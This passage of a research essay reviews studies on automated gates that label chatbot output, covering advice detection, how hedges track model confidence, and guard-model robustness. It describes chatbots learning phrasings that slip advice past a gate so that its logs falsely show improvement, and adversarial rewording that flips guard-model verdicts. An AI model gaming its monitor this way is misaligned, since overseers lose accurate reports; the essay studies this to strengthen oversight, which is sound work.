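A gate has to handle the output of language models, which doesn't closely resemble journals or Reddit. In *Backprompting* (2025), Cheng, Gentile and colleagues describe a detector that IBM built for such output. They define health advice as any text with an explicit recommendation or suggestion about what a person should do, whether the advice is good or bad.

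The researchers' main difficulty was a lack of labelled examples from models, so they made some. They took texts that people had written and had Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, generate a question that each text might answer. They then gave the model that question and kept its reply. A program grouped similar replies, a person labelled one from each group, and the rest of the group received the same label. They trained the detector, a small model called BART, first on a mixture of human-written texts and these replies, then on the replies alone.

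The test set, HeAL, has 402 samples, of which 241 contain health advice. The counts in the last two rows follow from the percentages.

| | IBM detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.3% | 81.6% |
| Precision | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| Recall | 85.1% | 93.4% |
| Advice missed, out of 241 | 36 | 16 |
| Other samples flagged, out of 161 | 23 | 58 |

The detector classified 15 more samples correctly than GPT-4o, a lead that is statistically significant only at the 90% level. A company that mainly feared missing advice would still have preferred GPT-4o, which missed fewer than half as many cases but raised more than twice as many false alarms. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

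Advice may be harder to recognise in chatbot replies than in journals, but the two studies can't establish this. The IBM detector's 85% is accuracy on two classes, while BioBERT's 0.93 is macro-F1 on three. Merging weak and strong advice removes most of that difference, and BioBERT still scores higher, with precision and recall of about 93% and 95% on its training genre, compared with 90% and 85% for the IBM detector.

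The tests also differed. BioBERT was trained on the conclusions of abstracts and tested on more sentences from the same collection, while the IBM detector was tested on a benchmark that wasn't part of its training material. The results on discussion sections showed that a change of text can lower scores by many points, even within medical publishing.

The definitions also conflict. Li and colleagues apply the label "weak advice" to a sentence saying that a blood measure "may be suitable as a diagnostic criterion" for liver disease. The sentence doesn't seem to contain an explicit recommendation, so it probably wouldn't count as advice under IBM's definition. Yet Cheng and colleagues trained their detector on the medical sentences and counted weak advice as advice, so the detector learned partly from labels that were broader than its own definition.

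The type of claim in an answer depends only loosely on the question, as those medical sentences show. Cheng and colleagues turned 2,747 sentences of advice into questions and had Llama answer them. Only 18% of the replies were labelled "health advice". Another 53% were about health but gave no advice, and the rest were about something else. One original sentence told public health specialists in Georgia which measures to prioritise for HIV patients, but Llama's reply to the resulting question announced a conference.

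The labels were imperfect, too. In a check of 40 of these replies, the only errors were five that the procedure had marked as advice although they contained no explicit recommendation. A detector trained on such labels would tend to treat medical vocabulary as a sign of advice, which would be a problem for a chatbot that mostly explains things. HeAL can't show how much this would matter in daily use, because 60% of its samples are advice, while Cheng and colleagues found only 8 cases among 5,000 samples from a real service.

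### Investment advice without an instruction

US financial rules put even more weight on circumstances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates "investment advice", and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, regulates "recommendations". Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Between the Lines* that both terms typically involve a personalised "call to action" to buy, sell or hold specific securities. The call is personal because it relates to the recipient's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. The rules set out principles instead of listing forbidden phrases, so deciding whether they cover a message requires context, precedent and expert judgement.

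Verbs are a weak guide to whether a sentence is advice, as two invented examples show. "You should spread your savings over several kinds of bond" is worded as advice, but it names no security and could appear in a school textbook. "This bond pays a fixed income and matures in the year you retire" has no advisory verb, but it comes much closer to a recommendation if a chatbot writes it to a client who has just given their age and asked for a safe income. ESMA's "people like you" example works in the same way.

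Li, Williams and their co-authors at the asset manager BlackRock tested whether language models can detect investment advice that develops over a conversation. They had models, mostly GPT-4o, write two kinds of dialogue. In the *sequential* kind, the user starts with harmless questions and presses harder until the assistant gives advice in the last turn. In the *contextual* kind, each turn is harmless alone, and the advice emerges only from the turns taken together. Short dialogues had five turns and long ones had ten.

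Another language model, acting as judge, read each whole conversation and decided whether it contained investment advice. In one setup it received only instructions. In the others it also saw six labelled conversations, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the one being judged. The table gives the judge's recall.

| Examples shown to the judge | Sequential, short | Sequential, long | Contextual, short | Contextual, long |
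|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Six at random | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Six similar ones | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Without examples, the judge missed about half of the contextual cases, or more in long conversations, even though its instructions described this pattern and the need to consider the whole conversation. Similar examples brought recall above 0.8 for both conversation lengths. For sequential dialogues, random examples did slightly better than similar ones, perhaps because some of the similar ones were deliberately misleading.

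Recall alone can't show whether the judge had become better at recognising advice, because a judge that flagged every conversation would score 1.00 in every column. Seeing examples may only have made this judge flag more conversations, including harmless ones. Li and colleagues at BlackRock chose recall because a missed case is worse for a regulated firm than a false alarm, and they acknowledge that a working system would have to consider false alarms too.

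The reference labels also came from a model, which labelled conversations written by models, without review by a lawyer or compliance officer. The published examples suggest that this matters. In the contextual one, the user asks five general questions about bonds, such as how volatile markets affect them and how to diversify. The researchers say the answers together "may allow a user to infer a personalized investment strategy". But the user reveals nothing about their savings, age or goals, and the assistant names no particular bond. A judge applying the test of a personalised call to action could reasonably find no advice here. Some of the misses in the table may therefore be disagreements about the definition of advice.

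The sequential example is clearer but still debatable. The user's last question is how to maximise returns with a low tolerance for risk, and the assistant replies that its company's high-yield bond products "are structured to achieve this". That sentence connects a product with what the user wants without using "should" or a command. The reply continues with "We recommend keeping an eye on our market insights", which has the most obviously advisory verb in the exchange but recommends only some reading. A keyword filter would flag this sentence but not the one about bonds.

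The BlackRock team ran the same experiment for financial advice in general, and the judge, given no examples, found 88% of short contextual cases and 86% of long ones. The difficulty with investment advice therefore can't come only from advice being spread over several turns. Part of it seems to come from the narrower idea of investment advice, which requires the judge to decide whether general talk about bonds amounts to steering somebody towards a purchase.

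The team didn't test a keyword filter, so these results don't directly measure how well wording alone would work. The judge had far more information than a filter would, since it could read the user's questions and connect the turns. A filter that checked one sentence at a time would have little chance of detecting advice in a conversation where no single turn gives it.

Sending doubtful cases to a person, as Ni and colleagues suggest for fact-checking, would still miss many of the judge's mistakes, because the judge was often highly confident about contextual conversations even when it was wrong.

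## Does a model's wording reflect how sure it is and where the claim came from?

In Smith and Clark's trivia experiment, people's hedges were a fair guide to what they knew. A language model's hedges may have little to do with whether its answers are right, because it can learn where people usually write "probably" without learning how likely its own answer is to be right. If models hedged the way people do, a gate could send every claim marked "probably" for a closer check and treat "according to" as a sign that the model had looked something up.

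### How training shapes the hedge

A model first learns from text that people wrote. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted epistemic markers in several text collections and found that their frequency varied greatly with the kind of text. Markers that were common in the collections also tended to be common in commercial chatbots' answers, with a rank correlation between 0.33 and 0.53 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The researchers couldn't find out whether the chatbots had learned from these texts, so this is only indirect evidence that training text determines the choice of hedge.

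In their other experiment, six commercial models answered the same 250 trivia questions in different social roles, such as an employee trying to impress the boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. In strict hierarchies, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. How well their hedges matched their mistakes also varied sharply between roles. A person might also hedge more in front of a monarch, but out of politeness, and a gate that treated those hedges as doubt would be wrong about both the person and the model.

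After this first stage, companies usually train a chatbot on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they would choose. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If raters dislike hedged answers, the chatbot will learn to drop its hedges, even though its answers are no more likely to be right.

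In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found signs of a bias against hedging in models from 2023. In the comparisons used to train one open reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The difference is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The reward model's own bias was much stronger. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with a strengthener 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. Chatbots with preference training also used more strengtheners than hedges, while earlier versions of the same models did the opposite.

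Those chatbots' markers did give some indication of accuracy. On four-option multiple-choice questions, answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. But when not asked for hedges or step-by-step reasoning, the chatbots included a marker in only 5% of answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, roughly as often as on answers that began with something like "I'm certain". An unhedged answer therefore seems confident to readers, even if the model never hedges.

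Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, most of which ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. They changed only the opening of each answer, from "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", so hedged answers couldn't score lower because they were worse answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models picked it less often than when neither answer was hedged, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

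One of the five was the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. It had the smallest penalty for hedging, 9.4 points, compared with 23 to 31 for the four newer models. The comparison makes the old model look better than it is, because it did little better than guessing on some of the tasks and so had less accuracy to lose. Still, the bias clearly hasn't disappeared. A sensible rater would at least prefer a hedged wrong answer to the same answer without the hedge. On maths questions, the benchmark's leading reward model did so less than 1% of the time.

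Fein and colleagues almost removed the penalty. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for hedged answers, averaged the lists for the same answers without the hedge, and used the difference as a direction representing hedging. They then subtracted that direction from every new list before the model computed its score. The penalty shrank to less than 2 points for three of the models and became a small bonus for hedging in the other two, including the old one. Average accuracy on the standard benchmark stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so it's unknown whether its hedges would become more informative.

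Preference training suppresses hedges, but training on worked solutions can add them. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. A language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. After this training, a small Llama model's rating on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while two measures of its internal confidence, one based on the probabilities it gave to words and the other on its internal activity, each rose by about 0.05. The model had picked up the solutions' hesitations and self-corrections without becoming less confident.

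### What a model's "probably" is worth

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still consistently. If it wrote "probably" only for claims it would repeat 95% of the time, a gate could adjust for that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are consistent in this way.

They told each model to hedge when uncertain, with at most one marker per sentence. The model answered a question and then answered it again 20 times. Another language model compared each sentence *s* of the original answer with each new answer, and gave the comparison a score *x* of 0 for agreement, 1 for a contradiction and 0.5 if it was unclear. The model's confidence in the sentence is then:

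confidence(*s*) = 1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀) ÷ 20

*Marker internal confidence*, or MIC, is the average of these values over all *n* sentences in which the model used a given marker during a given task:

MIC = (confidence(*s*₁) + confidence(*s*₂) + … + confidence(*s*ₙ)) ÷ *n*

Suppose a model used "probably" in three sentences (the real study required at least ten):

| Sentence | Agree | Unclear | Contradict | Confidence |
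|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is probably French. | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The author is probably Irish. | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0.70 |
| The singer was probably born in Lyon. | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.45 |

The MIC of "probably" is (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.45) ÷ 3, or 0.70. If the model later writes "probably" in a sentence where its confidence is 0.95, the MIC is 0.25 too low. Confidence here means consistency, not accuracy, so a model that made the same mistake 20 times would score 1.

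Liu and Cohan measured 13 models on 11 datasets. They calculated each marker's MIC on one part of a dataset and used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with that marker. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. The mean over all 13 models works out to about 0.12 for the same dataset and 0.20 for a different one. For comparison, people typically take "highly likely" to mean a probability 0.20 higher than "likely".

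The table shows how this happens with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It gives the model's MIC for five markers on four datasets. PopQA has questions about the makers of films and books and about people's birthplaces and jobs, SimpleQA has short but hard factual questions, WNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SciQ has science exam questions.

| Marker | PopQA | SimpleQA | WNLI | SciQ |
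|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

People typically take "probably" to mean about 70%. For this model, it meant from 58% to 96%, and "possibly" on science questions went with more confidence than "probably" on films and books. A gate that held back every "possibly" and released every "probably" would stop many consistent answers about science and let through many inconsistent ones about authors. The values vary mostly with the difficulty of the task. In several of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's MIC on a dataset and the model's accuracy there was above 0.6.

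Within each task, a model's markers also had similar MICs, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their average. The two newest Gemini models in the study had some of the smallest errors across tasks, but also the smallest spread, at 8%. If every marker stands for a confidence of about 0.9, the MIC will predict new sentences well, but the model's choice of marker will give a gate almost no information.

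Even if the values shift between tasks, the order of the markers might stay the same, and a gate could then at least treat "possibly" as weaker than "probably". Liu and Cohan ranked the markers in each dataset, counting the absence of a hedge as a marker, and found that most models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 between datasets. Models are usually most consistent in sentences they don't hedge, so this "marker" tends to rank first in every dataset, which inflates the correlation.

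A single item with the same rank in two lists can raise the correlation between them. Suppose the order in one task is "probably", "might", "possibly", and in another it is "possibly", "probably", "might". The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.5. Adding unhedged sentences at the top of both raises it to 0.4, although the order of the hedges hasn't changed in either list.

Without the unhedged sentences, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 and Gemini-3-Flash's from 0.76 to 0.03. The median over all 13 models fell from 0.77 to 0.39. The correlation didn't fall for two models. Qwen3-1.7B's stayed at about 0.78, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.68 to 0.80. So for most models, the presence of a hedge gives a gate some information, but the choice of hedge gives much less.

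The result might look better with another measure of confidence. Gani and colleagues tried three measures on their models' written reasoning. The correlation between how decisive the reasoning sounded and the model's confidence was 0.63 when confidence was measured from word probabilities, but only 0.10 when it was measured by resampling, as Liu and Cohan also did. It isn't obvious which measure is right. Word probabilities partly reflect phrasing, so they may match the wording well for that reason alone, whereas resampling tests whether the claim itself is stable.

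### Markers against accuracy

For most gates, whether an answer is right matters more than whether the model would repeat it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, had already studied how epistemic markers relate to correctness, using seven models and seven datasets. They gave each marker a value equal to the share of correct answers among those that contained it. If a model was right in 80 of the 100 answers where it wrote "fairly certain", the phrase had a value of 80% on that dataset.

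The pattern was similar. With these values, the average calibration error (the gap between expected and actual accuracy) was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 on other datasets. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.21.

The researchers also had the models state their confidence as a number, and the error was 16.6 points. Within a dataset, a table assigning a probability to each phrase had about half the error of the models' own percentages, but across datasets its error was slightly higher. A company whose chatbot has one narrow job could build such a table from a few thousand checked answers, but would have to rebuild it when it changed the model or the job.

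Even a good table would list few markers with low accuracy. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time, so the models almost never had a phrase that reliably meant "this is wrong". Liu and colleagues found that more accurate models used markers more consistently from one dataset to the next, which gives some reason to expect better from today's models. Results for the newer models in Liu and Cohan's study were mixed, as the larger ones had more stable markers but weren't better at telling them apart.

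### Improving the match

Asking a model to hedge honestly helps a little. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, compared this with training. They had a model answer each of several thousand trivia questions ten times, then added a hedge to each answer based on the share of the other answers that were compatible with it. They chose the hedges using a scale based on how people understand such words. For example, an answer got "possible" if the share was 40% to 55%, "likely" if it was 55% to 70% and "certain" if it was above 90%. They then trained the model on its own hedged answers.

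The table shows how well the wording matched the consistency of the answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After training | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Training helped far more than prompting and lowered the largest model's accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The improvement carried over to two other collections of questions, where that model scored 0.76 and 0.77. But all three collections contain short factual questions, so this was a milder change than the switch from film trivia to science exams that disrupted the markers in Liu and Cohan's study.

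These are small open models, and the method needs access to the model's training. A company that rents a model may have to correct the wording afterwards instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one such method, which consistently beat prompting. It can only be as good as the confidence estimate it starts from, and the most robust estimate came from repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. A gate with enough compute to sample each answer many times could also use the resulting number directly and ignore the hedge.

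A prompt that improves hedging by one standard can worsen it by another. Earlier research had found that telling models they have excellent awareness of their own confidence brings their hedges closer to human usage. When Liu and Cohan gave four models this prompt, the models' markers became harder to tell apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread of the MICs fell from 29% to 13%. In the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested, the same kind of prompt made answers more accurate but had no other effect.

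The match between a model's wording and its confidence can also improve as a side effect of training. Gani and colleagues compared two reasoning models built on the same 8-billion-parameter base, one of which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. That model sounded more confident and gave lower probabilities to its words, which brought its wording and its confidence closer together, even though it wasn't trained to hedge accurately. On a set of very hard expert questions, its score for the match was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the other model. A company that replaces one model with another therefore can't assume that the new model's hedges will be as informative, even if both models have the same base.

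### Named sources

An accurate hedge would show how stable an answer is, but not where it came from. Phrases such as "according to" seem to give the source, but they are easy to imitate. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, their largest model, before the extra training, answered that Bruce Beresford had directed *Two of Us*. When the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson instead, "according to IMDb", a film database, and added that it couldn't be certain. The experiment tested what models produce from their training alone, and the researchers describe no step in which the model looked anything up in IMDb. The model had probably learned that people who write about films often cite it.

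"According to IMDb" makes two claims that a gate has to check separately. The first is that IMDb lists Henderson as the director, which anyone can look up. The second is that the model got its answer from IMDb, which would be false here even if IMDb did list him, because the model guessed. A gate that accepted the phrase as proof of a lookup would treat that guess as a sourced fact.

Chatbots can also name the wrong source without hedging. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used a hedge such as "it appears" in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if all those hedges were in wrong answers, about nine in ten wrong answers had none. Chatbots have improved a great deal since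 then, so the error rate is out of date, but the result shows that a missing hedge can reveal little about whether an attribution is right.

A company that runs its own chatbot can record whether the model ran a search and which documents came back, so it doesn't have to rely on the wording. If a reply contains "according to the leaflet" and the record shows no leaflet, the gate can block the reply without analysing the sentence further. If the leaflet is there, the gate still has to compare it with the claim, because a model can retrieve a document and then write something the document doesn't support.

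A record of searches is less useful for checking phrases like "I recall" or "as far as I know", which suggest that the claim comes from memory. The record can show that no search took place, but not which training text, if any, supports the claim. In Liu and Cohan's examples, such phrases look like ordinary hedges. On PopQA, GPT-5's MIC was 0.75 for "as far as I know" and 0.81 for "likely", while Qwen3-32B's was 0.59 for "to my knowledge" and 0.63 for "likely".

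"Presumably" should mark a conclusion the writer has inferred. Yet Qwen3-32B used it on all 11 datasets, including the one that asks who wrote a book or where somebody was born, which people usually remember rather than work out. The MIC of "presumably" was within 0.04 of that of "likely" on nine of the 11, so the model may treat the two words as near synonyms. The figures don't prove this, since two words can accompany equal confidence and still mark different sources. None of these studies directly tested whether a model writes "presumably" more often when it has inferred something.

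### Stated reasons

When a chatbot writes "You have a cough, which suggests a virus", it presents the cough as the reason for its conclusion, but that conclusion may have a different cause. Suppose the user also mentioned that a friend, a nurse, thought it was a virus. A researcher can test whether this remark affected the answer by deleting it and asking again. If the chatbot now suggests a bacterial infection, the remark had influenced the answer, even though its first explanation mentioned only the cough.

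Reasoning models write out many such steps before they answer. Gani and colleagues cite several studies, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), as evidence that these steps are often only weakly connected to the process that produces the answer. Their own results suggest a similar problem with the steps' tone, since reasoning training made the models sound more hesitant without lowering their confidence. A "wait, let me check" in the written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model was unsure at that point.

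A gate can check whether the premises are true and support the conclusion without tracing what made the model write them. But it can't rely on the stated reasons to detect whether something improper influenced the answer, such as a sponsor's wishes or the user's hopes. For that, it would have to vary the input and check whether the answer changes.

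## Does the label survive when the same claim is reworded?

Varying the input is a way to test gates as well as chatbots. A tester rewords a sentence without changing what it does for the reader, runs both versions through the gate and compares the labels. A sound gate gives both versions the same label, because both need the same check.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, write this requirement as a formula for guard models, which are classifiers that screen chatbots' replies for harmful content. If *a*₀ is the original reply and *A* is a set of paraphrases of it, then:

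label(*a*) = label(*a*₀) for every *a* in *A*

A gate that labelled every sentence "factual" would satisfy the formula, so a tester also has to check that sentences with different functions get different labels.

### Five rewordings of one piece of advice

Suppose a gate uses a short cue list. It tries these rules in order and stops at the first match:

1. A verb in the command form at the start, "should" or "recommend" means advice.
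2. "I think" or "in my view" means opinion.
3. "May", "might", "must" or "probably" means inference.
4. Anything else is factual.

Here is what it does with "Take ibuprofen with food" and five rewordings:

| Sentence | Cue found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Take ibuprofen with food. (original) | command form | Advisory |
| You should take ibuprofen with food. | should | Advisory |
| You need to take ibuprofen with food. | none | Factual |
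| I think you'd better take ibuprofen with food. | I think | Opinion |
| You may want to take ibuprofen with food. | may | Inferential |
| Many people take ibuprofen with food. | none | Factual |

The label changes in four of the five rewordings. Two of the new labels are plainly wrong, because "You need to" and "I think you'd better" still tell the reader what to do.

"You may want to" is harder to judge. A pharmacist may mean it as a polite instruction or may be leaving the choice to the patient. A gate that enforces rules on professional advice should probably treat it as advice either way, as ESMA does with "this might be appropriate for you". A different label is justified for a gate that allows suggestions but blocks orders. Even then, the right label would be something like "weak advice", which the study of medical abstracts used, rather than the cue list's "inferential".

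The rewording "Many people take ibuprofen with food" loses most of the original's force, and whether it still counts as advice depends on what the user asked.

Adding "need to" and "may want to" to the first rule would fix two rows of the table, but the rule would then count "You may want to sleep more than usual while you have flu" as advice, when it describes a symptom.

People also disagree about which rewordings keep the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told a language model to reword claims from scientific papers and preserve their meaning. Four researchers compared 282 of the rewordings with the originals and judged 82% consistent in meaning. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.25. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all items get the same label, and a statistic less sensitive to this gave 0.71, but the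 researchers still often disagreed about which rewordings had gone too far. A common problem was that the model inserted "roughly" before a number. "Roughly 30%" is harder to refute than "30%", so the reworded claim is slightly different even though both are factual claims.

### Who does the rewording

Some rewording is ordinary variation. A model might write "take it with food" in one reply and "it's best after a meal" in the next, and translation varies the wording further. Nobody is trying to change the label, so a company can estimate how often this variation causes labelling errors by labelling a sample of replies by hand.

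The chatbot can also learn phrasings that pass the gate. Suppose a company trains its chatbot partly on whether replies pass. The chatbot writes several replies to each question, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. If the gate blocks "You should take ibuprofen with food" but allows "Many people take ibuprofen with food", the chatbot shifts towards the second phrasing. This can happen without the chatbot giving less advice or intending to deceive anybody.

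The gate's own records could then be misleading. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 replies give advice before training, and the gate catches 80 of them by their wording. After training, the chatbot gives advice just as often, but only 15 of those replies contain a listed cue, so recall falls from 80% to 15%. In the gate's records, blocked advice drops by 81%, which looks like better behaviour.

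The reward models described earlier marked down hedged answers even when hedging was appropriate, which shows that a training signal can favour wording over meaning. Instructions could have a similar effect. A chatbot told never to tell users what to do might simply replace "you should" with "many people find". The company can guard against both by keeping the gate's verdicts out of training and by labelling fresh replies by hand whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

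A label is hardest to keep stable when someone wants to change it, because that person can keep trying new wordings. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams edited texts to change the labels given by three classifiers, which looked for problems such as propaganda, rumours and false claims. Between them, the teams changed the label in nearly all cases. They could make any small edit, so the results measure sensitivity to small edits in general, not only to paraphrase.

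But many of the edits also changed the meaning. People checked 100 successful edits from each team, all from the fact-checking part of the competition, and the share that kept the meaning ranged from 7% to 99%. One team changed the label of every fact-checking text but kept the meaning in only 7% of its checked edits. Another changed 68% of the labels and kept the meaning in 96% of its checked edits, so it changed the label without changing the meaning on about 65% of texts, compared with about 7% for the first team. The competition's automatic score still put the first team well ahead. A company could misjudge its gate just as badly if it uses software to decide whether a reworded test sentence still means the same.

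The strongest entries often needed hundreds or thousands of attempts per text, so Przybyła's group suggests limiting access to the classifier. That would slow down an outsider but wouldn't stop a chatbot trained against the classifier.

### Flip rates in guard models

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models, two each from Meta, IBM and Google, on ordinary paraphrases. A guard model gives a reply a score between 0 and 1 and labels it safe above 0.5. One of the six scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. The two sentences aren't quite equivalent, since the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe, but both are harmless refusals, and the model would have blocked the second.

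The flip rate in this study is the share of original replies with at least one paraphrase that gets the other label. The table shows its range across the six models.

| Score of the original reply | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | 36% | 75% |
| Uncertain (between 0.25 and 0.75) | 24% | 83% |
| Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | 0.06% | 0.8% |

These rates depend on how many paraphrases each reply has. If every paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, 40% of replies with ten paraphrases would have at least one flip. The rates for confidently unsafe replies include values of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few replies fell into that group. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some flips may reflect real changes in meaning. The pattern is still worrying for a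 gate, because the stable labels are mostly on replies it would release anyway.

A guard model's verdict on a text can change even when the text doesn't. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests and on replies to them. Adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each request, much as a chatbot does when it looks something up, flipped the verdict on the request in 10.9% of cases on average. It also flipped the verdict on the reply in 8.4% of cases, although the replies were unchanged. Of the flipped verdicts on requests, 72% went from right to wrong, as did 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 flipped verdicts on replies.

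A single added passage caused most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages caused flips too. Telling the models about the passages, or having them reason for longer, helped only slightly. Context can be essential for recognising advice, especially when it builds up over several turns, but giving a gate more text also exposes it to more irrelevant text.

### Judges swayed by hedges

A language model used as a judge reads the whole sentence instead of searching for listed words, so it might be able to ignore differences in phrasing. The available studies had judges grade answers, review papers or verify claims, and none asked them to sort sentences into the four claim types. But the studies show whether a judge can ignore a hedge that is irrelevant to its task.

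*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether LLM judges grade the same factual answers differently when a hedge or a strengthener is added. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. GPT-4o correctly accepted 92.7% of one set of right answers when they were plain, 91.2% with a strengthener and 73.7% with a hedge. It correctly rejected 82.1% of wrong answers from the same source when they were plain and 88.6% with a hedge. Hedging made the judge more likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People graded 100 of the items in each version and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

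The bias varied between models. Hedges barely changed GPT-4-turbo's judgments, while the small Llama 3 8B accepted only 47.8% of hedged correct answers, compared with 95.0% of plain ones. All of these models are now old.

Newer judges have a similar bias when they assess quality. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, once in confident wording and once in hedged wording, without changing the scientific content. Six language models reviewed both versions, and all six favoured the confident one. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version, compared with 2.8% for which it would have accepted only the hedged one. Some of these differences are chance, because a judge's scores vary from run to run, but chance alone would produce about as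 many in each direction.

The hedged versions were unusually cautious, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so everyday differences in style would probably affect scores less. Hedges seem to matter more than strengtheners, since adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three judges tested, while removing strengtheners significantly affected only one judge's scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other, so high overall agreement with people doesn't rule out a bias towards certain wording.

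Judges are steadier when they have specific evidence to compare with a claim. In a study of reworded scientific claims, Wu and colleagues asked 11 open models whether a table or figure supported each claim. Most kinds of rewording did not significantly reduce accuracy. But when the evidence contradicted a claim, rewriting the claim more cautiously made all 11 models more likely to call it supported, by 2 to 9 percentage points. The final verdict rarely changed because most models gave the same answer in nearly all of ten attempts. A shift of that size could decide the label when the attempts are evenly split.

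Hedges thus lowered the marks in the studies of answers and papers but made these claims more acceptable. Part of the increase in acceptability is reasonable, because "approximately 46.6%" is true in more situations than "46.6%". The effect remained after the researchers removed rewordings that hedged a number or a comparison, though their filter couldn't catch every change of meaning. A designer can't correct for hedges with one fixed adjustment, because the direction of the bias depends on what the judge has to decide.

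Steady average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to identify the step where a task went wrong. Paraphrasing part of the text raised its accuracy by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Yet the model chose a different step in 44 of 285 records. Twelve answers went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Some of those changes might have happened without any paraphrase.

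Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the label. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks by whether automation could affect them. When the instructions were paraphrased in three ways, with the same definitions and thresholds, the model gave the original label for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. A company could therefore change more than a tenth of its labels just by rewording its judge's prompt.

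### How phrasing affects what a model accepts

Phrasing can also affect whether a model accepts a claim as true. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, present EoBench, a test that expresses each false belief in 19 ways. They generated 65,778 statements from 3,462 facts, gave them to 18 models and analysed the 16 that already knew enough of the facts.

For example, after reading that London is the capital of France, a model answered whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. No to Paris and yes to London counted as accepting the false statement, and the reverse counted as keeping to the fact. The score is the number of times the model accepted the false statement divided by the number of times it did one or the other. A model that accepted 60 false statements, kept to the fact in 20 cases and gave inconsistent answers in another 20 would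 score 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

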